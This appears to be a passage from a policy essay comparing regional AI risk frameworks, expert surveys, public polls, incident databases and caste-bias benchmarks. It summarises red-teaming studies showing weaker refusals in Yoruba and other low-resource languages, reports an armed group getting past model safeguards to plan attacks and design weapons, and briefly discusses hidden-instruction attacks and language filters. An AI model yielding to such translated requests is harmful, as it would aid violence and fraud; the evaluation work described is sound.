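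A framework may also omit a risk because it is out of scope. NIST's profile covers only generative AI, so one would not expect a chapter on warehouse robots. NIST may have considered robots a serious risk and left them to another document.

All three lists come from public bodies, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of nationality from the effect of being written by government or industry. But the bodies have different interests. TC260 works under a regulator that controls online content. ASEAN needs agreement among governments with very different political systems, which favours risks that no government objects to including.

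Drafters also borrow from each other. ASEAN drew on Singapore's work, and Singapore had followed American and European debates. An expert named Hong told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China's framework further into line with international norms. Borrowing makes the lists more alike, so the comparison may understate how much a list depends on who drafts it. The gap in dates makes the lists less alike, so it may lead the comparison to overstate this.

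The entry on export controls is therefore the clearest sign that where drafters work affects which risks they list, since American officials were unlikely to list their own government's trade policy as an AI risk. But the entry reflects a dispute between governments rather than something Chinese engineers noticed about how models fail.

Some risks that affect these regions already appear in frameworks written elsewhere. NIST's profile, for example, notes that models perform worse in languages with little training data, and that this can exclude people. A Kenyan engineer might describe the problem in more detail or give it higher priority.

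### Testing models across languages

Joint tests can show whether a risk on such a list is real. The ten-language exercise that Dias describes involved Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The participants translated several thousand prompts, gave them to two openly available models, and had both people and an AI judge assess the answers. They found that safeguards were weaker outside English, by an amount that depended on the language and the kind of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied from case to case.

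A bank could use an AI judge to grade 10,000 chatbot replies in Swahili cheaply overnight, but if the judge misreads Swahili, it could rate an unsafe chatbot as safe. The bank would need Swahili speakers to grade at least a sample of the replies.

In late 2024, Singapore organised an exercise with Humane Intelligence, a US non-profit, to look for cultural bias in four language models. Participants came from nine Asian countries (China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam) and tested the models in English and their own languages. They wrote prompts based on stereotypes they knew instead of translating a ready-made test. They found biased answers in both English and regional languages, and gender stereotypes were the most common kind of bias.

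The number of biased answers does not show which language is least safe, because people may have tried harder or more often in some languages than in others. The translated test is better for comparing languages, since each model gets the same prompts, while the open-ended search is better for finding problems that a fixed test does not cover. The search also drew on people from Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, which have little or no part in most groups that write frameworks.

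### Several frameworks or one

Turobov and colleagues argue for several regional frameworks. They analysed 327 policy documents from ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work and gender equality, but pursued them in different ways.

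To reduce bias, for example, APEC uses regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision, while the African Union wants more representative data. The researchers call such approaches functionally equivalent and argue that countries can cooperate without identical rules.

Their evidence supports the first half of that argument better than the second, because the documents show that the organisations share broad aims but not that their methods work equally well. For example, a sandbox and a new dataset could leave very different numbers of women without loans. The sample is also less independent of Western governments than it might appear, since the United States belongs to both APEC and the G20.

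Still, a single global framework would have to settle disagreements about political content and trade or leave them out, and it could spread one group's mistakes everywhere. If Singapore and India test chatbots in different ways, each can learn from what the other finds. Governments also show little sign of agreeing on a single set of rules. In November 2026, President Trump rejected global AI regulation while President Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

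Having many frameworks mainly burdens those who must use several at once. A small Kenyan company selling a credit model in Singapore, Peru and the EU might have to describe the same fairness test in three different formats. Microsoft can hire people to do this, but the paperwork could make one of those markets unprofitable for the Kenyan company. The number of frameworks may therefore hurt the firms that regional frameworks are partly meant to help.

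Mappings between frameworks can reduce that cost. IMDA has mapped AI Verify to NIST's Generative AI Profile, and AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) links it to ISO/IEC 42001. A lender that has answered AI Verify's questions about accountability can find the matching ISO controls on roles and the reporting of concerns, and reuse its evidence for them.

The crosswalk between AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 often matches items only loosely. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 has five controls on documenting an AI system's resources, including its data, tools, computing power and staff, and the crosswalk links all five to one AI Verify item. A lender that satisfied that item with a short, general answer would still need more detailed documentation before an ISO audit.

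Mapping every framework to every other would also take a lot of work. Six frameworks would need 15 mappings, but only five if the others all mapped to one central framework. NIST partly fills that central role. Its *Crosswalk Documents* page lists mappings to several ISO/IEC standards, AI Verify and a South Korean guidebook. Outsiders can submit mappings, and NIST's staff review them before posting.

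This arrangement is efficient, but it means that frameworks are compared through NIST's categories. If a company used NIST's profile to translate between the Chinese framework and AI Verify, China's entry on export controls would have no obvious equivalent and could easily be left out. A risk identified by African auditors could be lost in the same way, unless the mapping also listed entries with no match.

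A more ambitious step would be mutual recognition, in which a regulator in one country accepts test results from another. Cai and Guan recommend it for testing tools and regulatory sandboxes. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, has also called for work on international recognition of evaluation results, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Regulators would first need evidence that two laboratories testing the same model get similar results, and the joint exercises could help provide it.

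China's framework names the new World AI Cooperation Organization as a place to align rules and technical standards. The UN's Global Dialogue includes many more countries. Neither has yet shown that it can get regulators to accept each other's tests.

Singapore may be better placed to broker technical agreements, because American and Chinese experts both work with it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) followed a scientific meeting on AI safety in May 2026. Its 14-member steering committee had six people from institutions in North America, five from China and three from Singapore, but none from Africa, Latin America, India or the rest of Southeast Asia.

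## How views of AI risk differ by region, and who is asked

A framework lists the risks its drafters agreed to publish. Researchers have also asked people about AI risk directly, through expert panels and opinion polls. The polls show large differences between countries in how much people worry about AI. The main expert panel had so few members outside Europe and North America that it could easily have missed such differences among experts.

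### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. This study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

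The experts considered 24 risks, which MIT researchers had distilled from 74 existing frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Putting 10 points on "catastrophic" meant giving a 10 percent chance of more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or something comparable but harder to measure, such as the global collapse of democracy.

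The experts made their estimates for two scenarios. If companies and governments added no new AI safeguards, the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. If they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity.

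| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapon design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that rushes unsafe systems to release | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | At least 5% |

These percentages are averages of personal judgments, and they may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The risks also overlap, since an AI-designed pathogen could count under both of the first two rows. Some averages come from few people. Only 34 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent.

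The order of the risks also depends on the question. Saeri and colleagues separately asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth by this measure but 20th by severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5 percent and large-scale disinformation at 22.1 percent. Two risks tied for fourth at 21.6 percent, so one or two different answers could have changed which risk came third.

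### Where the panel came from

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's web page, describes the experts as international. It mentions researchers from MIT, Harvard, Oxford, Stanford and Tsinghua, and staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes. The study's supplement gives the regions:

| Region | Share of those with a known region | Experts |
|---|---|---|
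| North America | 43% | 91 |
| Europe | 36% | 76 |
| Asia | 8% | 17 |
| Oceania | 7% | 15 |
| Middle East | 3% | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1% | 3 |
| Africa | 1% | 2 |
| Other | Under 1% | 1 |

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that 79 percent of their sample came from Europe or North America. But that percentage is based on regional counts that cover only 211 of the 272 experts. Depending on where the other 61 live, the true share could be anywhere from 61 to 84 percent. The regional counts include 17 experts from Asia, which has more than half of the world's people.

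The researchers tried to recruit widely. They used a public sign-up form, approached professional networks, and emailed people they had found through conferences, publications and referrals. They also asked participants to nominate colleagues. But conference lists and nominations tend to reach people in the same circles, and a bank supervisor in Dakar who has never published on AI risk would probably not have received an invitation.

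Parts of the questionnaire were also North American. The researchers adapted its list of economic sectors from a North American classification, and its definition of "national security" mentions the National Guard and the Marine Corps. These details probably did little harm, but the threshold of 100 billion dollars may matter more. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it could exclude a loss that ruined a smaller economy such as Kenya's, although the damage might qualify on another scale.

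Neither the paper nor its supplement breaks down the answers by region. Saeri and colleagues say that all their data are public, so someone else could attempt a breakdown if the files link answers to regions, but it would have little statistical power. Suppose 20 percent of the 167 Europeans and North Americans named some risk as a top concern, and 30 percent of the other 44 did. Even if both groups were random samples, that 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. A gap would have to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance, and detecting a 10-point gap reliably would take about 290 experts in each group. The two Africans in the sample are too few to show anything about African experts in general.

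### How the mix of experts can change a ranking

The panel's composition matters only if the groups disagree. To illustrate how much it could matter, using invented numbers, suppose 20 percent of the experts from Europe and North America name risk A, compared with 30 percent of the other experts. Suppose also that 24 percent of each group name risk B.

Europe, the United States and Canada have about 1.13 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 14 percent. The table compares the panel's actual mix with one that matches the world's population.

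| | Europe and North America | Everyone else | Panel mix (79 to 21) | Population mix (14 to 86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A (invented) | 20% | 30% | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| Risk B (invented) | 24% | 24% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

For risk A, the panel's result is 0.79 × 20 + 0.21 × 30 = 22.1 percent. With population weights, it is 0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 30 = 28.6 percent. Changing only the weights therefore moves risk B from first place to second.

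Risk A overtakes risk B once the experts from elsewhere count for more than 40 percent of the total, so an even split between the groups would reverse the ranking, and full population weights aren't needed. But if only 22 percent of the experts from elsewhere had named risk A, no weighting could have put it first.

### Whether to weight experts by population

Population is a poor basis for weighting experts' answers to factual questions. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on the model, and India's population of 1.4 billion doesn't make Indian experts more likely to be right about it. It would be better to give more weight to experts whose past predictions came true, but nobody has a track record on catastrophes that have never happened.

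The argument that survey results depend on who is asked is stronger when the question is partly about values. Experts who choose their top three concerns are judging which harms matter most as well as which are likely. Saeri and colleagues similarly consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk largely a matter of evidence, and disagreement about who is responsible for it largely a matter of values.

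Even then, weighting cannot make up for having too few respondents from a region. Africa has more than 1.5 billion inhabitants, about 18 percent of the world's population. Weighting each region by its population would have made each of the two African experts count about 110 times as much as a European or North American one, so a single unusual opinion could have decided the ranking. Experts are also a small and highly educated group, so two of them would be a weak guide to what Africa's population values.

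A better approach would be to recruit many more experts in the missing regions and publish each region's answers separately before combining them, so that readers could apply the weights that suit their question. A Kenyan expert on mobile-money fraud might also know facts about that risk that experts in Boston don't, which is a reason to include her regardless of how much weight her country gets.

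### Surveys of AI researchers

A larger survey, conducted in June and July 2024, reached more people in poorer countries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 people who had recently published AI papers. A quarter of respondents worked in the United States, 11 percent in the United Kingdom and 8 percent in China.

Another 17 percent, or 714 people, worked in low- and middle-income countries. Three-fifths of them were in China or India, which leaves about 286 people across the other 45 countries, an average of about six per country. The survey was only in English, and about 5 percent of the people invited completed it.

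O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only about 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the Delphi panel, because the questions were very different. A researcher could believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and still name job losses as the main worry, because they seem much more certain. Delphi experts had to put a number on any risk they claimed to know about. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier survey for asking 2,778 researchers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. They argue that asking for forecasts hides how varied and uncertain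 researchers' views are.

The survey also shows how the mix of respondents can affect a ranking. Only 18 percent of respondents were women, and 8 percent of them named bias as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of men. If half had been women, the overall share naming bias would have been about 6 percent instead of 4.5. Bias would then have risen from eighth place to fifth, assuming the other worries kept their shares.

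It is still unclear whether region has a similar effect. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers by gender, employer and several attitudes, but their only regional comparison was between researchers in the United Kingdom and the rest. They found no substantial divergence on any major issue. This is some evidence that AI researchers think alike across borders, perhaps because they read the same papers. But the comparison is a poor test, since most of the other researchers also worked in rich countries.

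Comparing the 714 researchers in poorer countries with the others would be more informative. The sample is large enough that a gap of two or three percentage points in the share who named jobs would probably be distinguishable from chance. However, the result would mostly reflect China and India.

### What the public thinks

Opinion polls cover many more countries. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that the median share across countries was 34 percent for those more concerned and 16 percent for those more excited.

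About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 19 percent of Indians and 16 percent of South Koreans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). American concern was still high in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 US adults and found 52 percent mainly concerned, up from 37 percent in 2021, as the research firm SSRS reported.

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a 32-country survey by the polling company Ipsos, found that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while those in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 percent of respondents in Britain said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50 percent.

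The Pew and Ipsos percentages are not comparable because Pew made people weigh concern against excitement, while Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately, and many people reported both. Someone who feels both equally would count as nervous in the Ipsos survey but not as mainly concerned in the Pew survey.

Some survey questions measure how much change people expect rather than how worried they are. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) calls Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, and reports that more than 80 percent of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect it to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. A translator who expects to lose her job to AI would also agree with that statement, so the Ipsos questions about benefits and excitement are better evidence of optimism.

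Public First, a British research firm, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

These results suggest that the public is less nervous in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America, which complicates the idea that expert panels leave out the regions where people are more worried. Adding experts from Asia and Latin America might therefore lower a panel's estimates of the risk of catastrophe, or it might make no difference, because experts and the public often disagree. For instance, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9 percent of AI researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in an earlier survey.

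The headline questions are also about AI in general, not specific risks. Indians could be less worried than Americans about AI in general and still more worried about voice-cloning scams. These polls therefore have no real figures that correspond to the invented percentages for risk A.

### Worry and exposure

People can be relaxed about a risk they face every day. India is one of the largest sources of visitors to ChatGPT, yet only about a fifth of Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI. This may be because AI has helped many of them, or because many have heard little about its failures. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 14 percent of people had heard nothing at all about AI.

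Records of actual harm have a similar problem to opinion surveys. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a count of incidents combines how many people are exposed to AI, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. The invented figures below show how misleading such a count can be.

| Invented figures | Country X | Country Y |
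|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 20 million | 5 million |
| Serious harms per million users | 50 | 100 |
| Serious harms | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share that reaches the news | 50% | 4% |
| Recorded incidents | 500 | 20 |

A database would show 25 times as many incidents in country X, although each user in country Y runs twice the risk. A researcher with the figures in the first two rows could correct the mistake. Mengesha and colleagues say that such data about use are missing or secret for most kinds of AI harm. They recommend estimating exposure from other sources, such as censuses and surveys, and drawing no conclusion when the estimates are too uncertain.

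Entries in an incident database can represent different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection, for cases in which chatbots encouraged American users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found twelve matching entries for 2025. By the model's estimate, these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because some entries described many users at once.

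### Which incidents reach the databases

These collections are heavily skewed towards a few countries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, as it stood on 5 May 2024. Of its 905 entries, 46.9 percent concerned the United States, 6.5 percent the United Kingdom and 5.9 percent China. The United States had 424 entries and India had 21, so the United States had roughly 85 times as many per person.

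Part of that gap comes from the way AIAAIC assigns countries. Its country field can refer to either where an incident originated or where it had its main effect, so an American chatbot that misleads someone in Delhi may count as an American incident. Americans were also early and heavy users of AI. But neither seems likely to explain an 85-fold gap.

Agarwal and Nene found that the AI Incident Database depended on a small group of people and news outlets. Anyone can submit an incident, yet four named people had submitted about half of the 657 entries. The most frequent sources were American and British, led by the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times. Those four people would probably not have heard about a bank's chatbot misleading customers in Dhaka if only Bengali newspapers had covered it.

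More recent figures show a similar gap for Africa. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, calculated that incidents from African countries made up about 4.2 percent of the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. The share in the OECD's incident monitor was about 1.3 percent. Lower AI use in Africa may explain some of the shortfall, but it cannot explain why the share is three times as high in one collection as in the other. The AI Incident Database's share is probably higher partly because it scans African news and fact-checking services.

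Most of the African incidents involved deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests that these harms may dominate because they are easy to discover. A deepfake of a politician is public, but a farmer wrongly rejected by a credit model may never learn that software made the decision. The databases are therefore not enough to conclude that African frameworks should concentrate on deepfakes.

Studies that use these collections have the same skew. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on three repositories that rely mostly on English-language reporting. It warns against treating its figures as global, and notes that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with what companies had disclosed to investors, has a related limitation, because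 media coverage favours large, English-speaking companies.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks in six countries, including India and South Africa, but mainly used free articles in English, so it may not reflect what everyone in those countries reads. For example, an Indian reader who gets the news in Hindi may see quite different AI stories from one who reads it in English.

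Better reporting from Africa might also confirm some existing priorities. According to a July 2026 report that Iradukunda describes, Boko Haram, an armed group in West and Central Africa, got past the safeguards of widely used models, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and used them to plan attacks and to design and troubleshoot weapons. The Delphi panel already ranked weapons and cyberattacks near the top, and experts from the Lake Chad region might well have agreed. They could also have explained how the group got past the safeguards, which would help developers protect people far beyond the region.

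## Whether the drafters' origins change what standards say

The case for worrying about where drafters come from rests on five claims:

1. The drafters come from a few regions.
2. People elsewhere know of risks that the drafters do not.
3. What the drafters know decides what enters the text.
4. Nobody checks for what the text leaves out.
5. The unchecked failures harm people.

Membership lists support the claim that drafters come from a few regions, at least if "come from" refers to where they live. But where people live is a poor guide to what they know. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues audited GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, for bias about caste and religion. Some of them work at Microsoft's research laboratory in India, but others are at the University of Michigan and Cornell, so an American committee that wanted advice on caste could have found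 it in the United States.

### A bias test without caste

Caste is the best-documented case of a risk that a widely used test left out. The 2022 Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) measures whether language models rely on stereotypes. It covers race, gender, religion and several other categories common in American debates, but not caste, a hereditary ranking that still affects jobs and marriage in India.

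In an Indian version of such a test, a question might describe Mr Agarwal and Mr Sharma discussing their financial plans and ask who is business-minded. Agarwal is a common surname among Baniyas, a caste stereotyped as traders. Nothing in the text indicates who is business-minded, so the correct answer is "unknown". A longer version adds that Mr Sharma negotiates hard and reinvests his profits. If a model still answers "Agarwal", it has probably relied on the stereotype over the text.

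Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, built a test of this kind in five steps:

1. They collected stereotypes through an open online form, which drew 241 responses from across India, and kept those that at least three people mentioned. They added others from earlier research and looked for a news or academic source for each. This left 307.
2. They checked the American question templates. In the eight categories they kept, they left 164 of 200 templates unchanged, adapted 20 and dropped 16. They also dropped the questions about race.
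3. They wrote 139 new templates, including 25 on caste and 41 on region. Two people familiar with Indian society reviewed each one.
4. They translated the questions into seven Indian languages and back again, to find poor translations for people to correct. This produced 49,108 questions in each of eight languages, including English.
5. They tested five openly available models.

The Indian team could use 82 percent of the 200 American BBQ templates without changes, so evidently many prejudices exist in both countries. But adapting BBQ could not have produced the caste questions, because it had no caste template.

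Models generally showed more bias in Indian languages than in English. When the text left the answer open, Google's Gemma chose the stereotyped group more often than the other group, by 2.5 percentage points in English and 15 points in Bengali.

The caste results are harder to interpret. On open caste questions in English, the models gave the stereotyped answer between 19 and 51 percent of the time. Meta's Llama had the highest rate, but a model that never answered "unknown" and chose between the two people at random would score 50 percent. When the text contradicted the stereotype, four of the models gave the stereotyped answer only 1 to 10 percent of the time. A small model from the Indian company Sarvam did so 29 percent of the time, which is close to random guessing among three options. These scores may therefore partly reflect limited ability rather than caste bias.

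Other methods give clearer evidence of caste bias. *FairI Tales* (2025) reports that models consistently judged Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, more negatively than Brahmins, whom it ranks highest. An MIT Technology Review investigation, reposted by The Living Library, found caste bias in ChatGPT and in Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

The American researchers may have known about caste, but they wrote their test for American English. The mistake was to treat it as a general test of bias. The claim about knowledge is therefore more convincing in a weaker form, which is that outsiders may know a problem exists but not think to test for it, or may not know that a surname like Agarwal signals a caste.

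The same applies to fraud. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests from India's IT ministry, covers requests for help with faking Aadhaar, the national biometric identity, or tricking users of UPI, an instant payment system. It also checks whether models refuse harmless questions, such as how to enrol in Aadhaar, since refusing them would fail the people who most need guidance. An engineer in California could easily understand both problems but would have little reason to think of them.

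Dias gives two more examples. Tests for toxic language can miss the coded words that people use for hate speech in many developing countries, and tools that detect AI-generated media have performed poorly on the low-quality video common there.

### Safeguards in other languages

Researchers can measure language gaps more directly than gaps in drafters' knowledge by giving a model the same harmful request in two languages and comparing how often it refuses. *LSR* (2026) did this for four West African languages, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) did it for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often harmful requests succeeded on seven openly available models. The Indian ministry's tests include harmful requests in four Indian languages and English.

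| Source and models | Result in English | Result in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| *LSR* | About 90% refused | 35–55% refused in four West African languages |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*: GPT-4o mini | Baseline | Refusal rate 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba |
| Same source: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Aya 101 | A significant share refused | None refused in Yoruba |
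| Same source: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Few attacks succeeded | Few attacks succeeded in Yoruba or Pidgin |
| *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*: seven open models | Not shown here | On average, 1–37% of attacks succeeded in languages with little training data |
| *Inspect India Evals*: five open models | All refused, with English and Indian languages combined | Same combined result |

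The reassuring Indian result is weak evidence because each model faced only five harmful prompts. A model that refused just 55 percent of such requests would refuse all five about one time in 20. The ministry's researchers themselves recommend at least 50 prompts per test.

Refusal rates can also mislead. If a model barely understands Yoruba, it may answer a request for a scam message with something irrelevant. That answer doesn't help the scammer, but it isn't a refusal either, so a refusal rate of zero can make the model look more dangerous than it is. Counting harmful answers can instead make the same model look safe when it has only failed to understand the requests. A later version that understood Yoruba better but had no better safeguards could be more dangerous. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* therefore recommends that researchers publish a measure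 of comprehension alongside any safety score.

The models named in the Yoruba comparison are also about two years old, and newer ones may do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood Yoruba well and still resisted most attacks in it. But the West African and Yoruba results, and the ten-language exercise that several governments ran in 2025, are good evidence that safeguards tested only in English can fail in other languages.

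Drafters already knew about the general problem, since NIST's 2024 profile mentioned it. But a committee without Yoruba speakers lacks the means to find out how large the gap is. According to the Yoruba comparison, automated judges cannot yet replace native speakers in reviewing answers.

### Who has changed a text

It is very hard to find cases in which a newcomer pointed out a missing risk and the committee added it. Such cases should exist if what drafters know decides what a standard says. Most of the better-documented changes involve someone with power over the text.

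One example is the dispute over the meaning of "risk" in European standards. ISO's definition concerns risk to the organisation. An expert who sits on both the international and European AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody on the international committee had challenged this definition until the European committee had to apply it to a law about people's safety and rights. Many experts sit on both committees, so new members were probably not the main cause of the dispute. The law gave the European committee a different task, and the European Commission could refuse to recognise a standard that did not fit the law.

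More than 240 organisations contributed to the AI Risk Management Framework over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision is in progress, according to the notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Both the original framework and the order to change it came from the United States, so the drafters' nationality cannot explain the change. A new government had different priorities and the authority to direct NIST.

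Funders can also influence which subjects a standard covers, as Coefficient Giving did with its grant for the Catastrophic Risk Annex, but there is no public evidence that it changed any particular control.

The African Union's strategy fits the argument better, because dozens of experts from across the continent informed it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe its four groups of risk: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. The EU's AI Act instead sorts AI uses by how risky they are. Okolo and Raji link the environmental group to Africa's experience of pollution from mining and oil. This link is plausible, but a development strategy would probably differ from a product-safety law even if the same people wrote both.

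There appears to be no published case of a security or safety committee adding a clause because someone from Africa, Latin America or South Asia told it about a local risk. This may be partly because committees keep their records confidential. But the known cases suggest that leverage matters at least as much as knowledge. The Commission could withhold legal recognition, the White House could give an order, and the African Union could write its own document, but an engineer in Nairobi with a good argument about Swahili can do none of these things.

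The first draft also matters, since later committees often start from an existing text. Corporate Europe Observatory cites figures from December 2023 showing that 35 percent of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81 percent of CENELEC's were adopted from IEC. These figures cover all subjects, not just AI. If an international committee overlooks a risk, European committees that adopt its text will overlook it too unless somebody objects.

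### Whether process standards escape the problem

A bias test can omit caste, but ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that requires an organisation to assess the risks of its own AI, so it does not depend on a complete list of prejudices. Staff at a lender in Delhi know about caste and will probably consider it if they assess those risks seriously, even if nobody on the ISO/IEC committee did. This is a strong answer to the claim that an omission leaves a risk unchecked.

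It works only if the assessors notice the risk. If the lender's managers all come from privileged castes, they may not think of testing surnames. NIST's framework addresses this in clause Govern 3, which, according to the text on NIST's site, gives priority to workforce diversity when organisations map, measure and manage AI risks. The White House order would presumably remove or rewrite that clause.

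The assessment also has to happen at the right company. The Delhi lender can test its own product but cannot retrain the underlying model. The model's developer may also have a certified process but have considered only the groups that matter most to its American customers. Each company could then pass its audit while assuming that the other had dealt with caste.

An auditor may not notice. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could follow every required step for detecting bias, comply with the law and still cause the harm. A small lender with no specialist is also likely to copy its risks from a published list, and so repeat the omissions that the process was supposed to avoid.

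However, people can check for a risk that no standard mentions. Tomar and colleagues did so, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe other cases. Three academic audits in India found that commercial face and speech recognition services did much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western benchmarks. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered experts to examine a facial recognition system meant to find fugitives. They found searches for more than 15,000 people not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

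Such checks depend on somebody having the time and, often, permission. Amnesty International tried to audit a government system that combines people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access. So people can still check for a risk that a standard omits, but the standard does not require them to.

### From a missing clause to a harmed person

The evidence that models produce biased output is much better than the evidence that this output has harmed people. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models were more likely to shortlist résumés with names from dominant castes. An employer who relied on such a model would presumably interview fewer Dalits, but the result does not show how many employers rely on one or whether any applicant missed out on a job because of it.

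The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes a small audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, none of the models chose a Dalit surname. When asked to polish a researcher's introduction, Gemini deleted the word "Dalit", which the researcher had chosen as an identity. The centre is a campaigning organisation and gives examples rather than rates, so its evidence is useful for showing what can happen but not how often.

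Even a proven injury would not show that a better standard would have prevented it. BBQ has covered disability since 2022, yet the five models that Tomar and colleagues tested were strongly biased against disabled people. A benchmark can therefore cover a category for years without developers fixing the problem. Corrections can also go wrong. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* reports that attempts to represent marginalised castes more often could lead models to link them with lower-paid jobs that need less education.

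Dias points to much graver harm, saying that AI-enabled hate speech and disinformation have fuelled violence in Myanmar, Syria, Sudan and Ethiopia. But war, politics and companies' business decisions also contributed, and there is no evidence of how much a different framework would have helped.

Researchers could now test this more directly for caste. They could measure caste bias in models before and after their developers adopt a benchmark such as BharatBBQ, and compare the change with that in models whose developers don't adopt one. If bias fell only in the first group, omitting caste from earlier benchmarks probably did real damage. If it fell equally in both groups, or in neither, the omission mattered less.

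### Shared attacks and scarce expertise

For security, the best objection to the argument is that computers mostly fail in the same ways everywhere. Limiting which accounts a chatbot can open protects a bank in Nairobi as well as one in Paris from hidden instructions, whatever language they are written in. A catalogue written entirely in Amsterdam could therefore protect a Kenyan bank well.

The objection is less convincing for defences that depend on language. A filter that recognises a suspicious instruction in English may miss the same instruction in Swahili. But an expert in Amsterdam can work out that filters need testing in every language a chatbot accepts, even if someone else has to write the Swahili tests.

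A related objection is that expertise matters more than origin. Gemini 2.0 Flash, made by the American company Google, did well in Yoruba. A small model from the Indian company Sarvam was among the more biased in Indian languages, though a larger, newer Sarvam model did better. A company's skill, training data and model size all seem to matter more than its home country.

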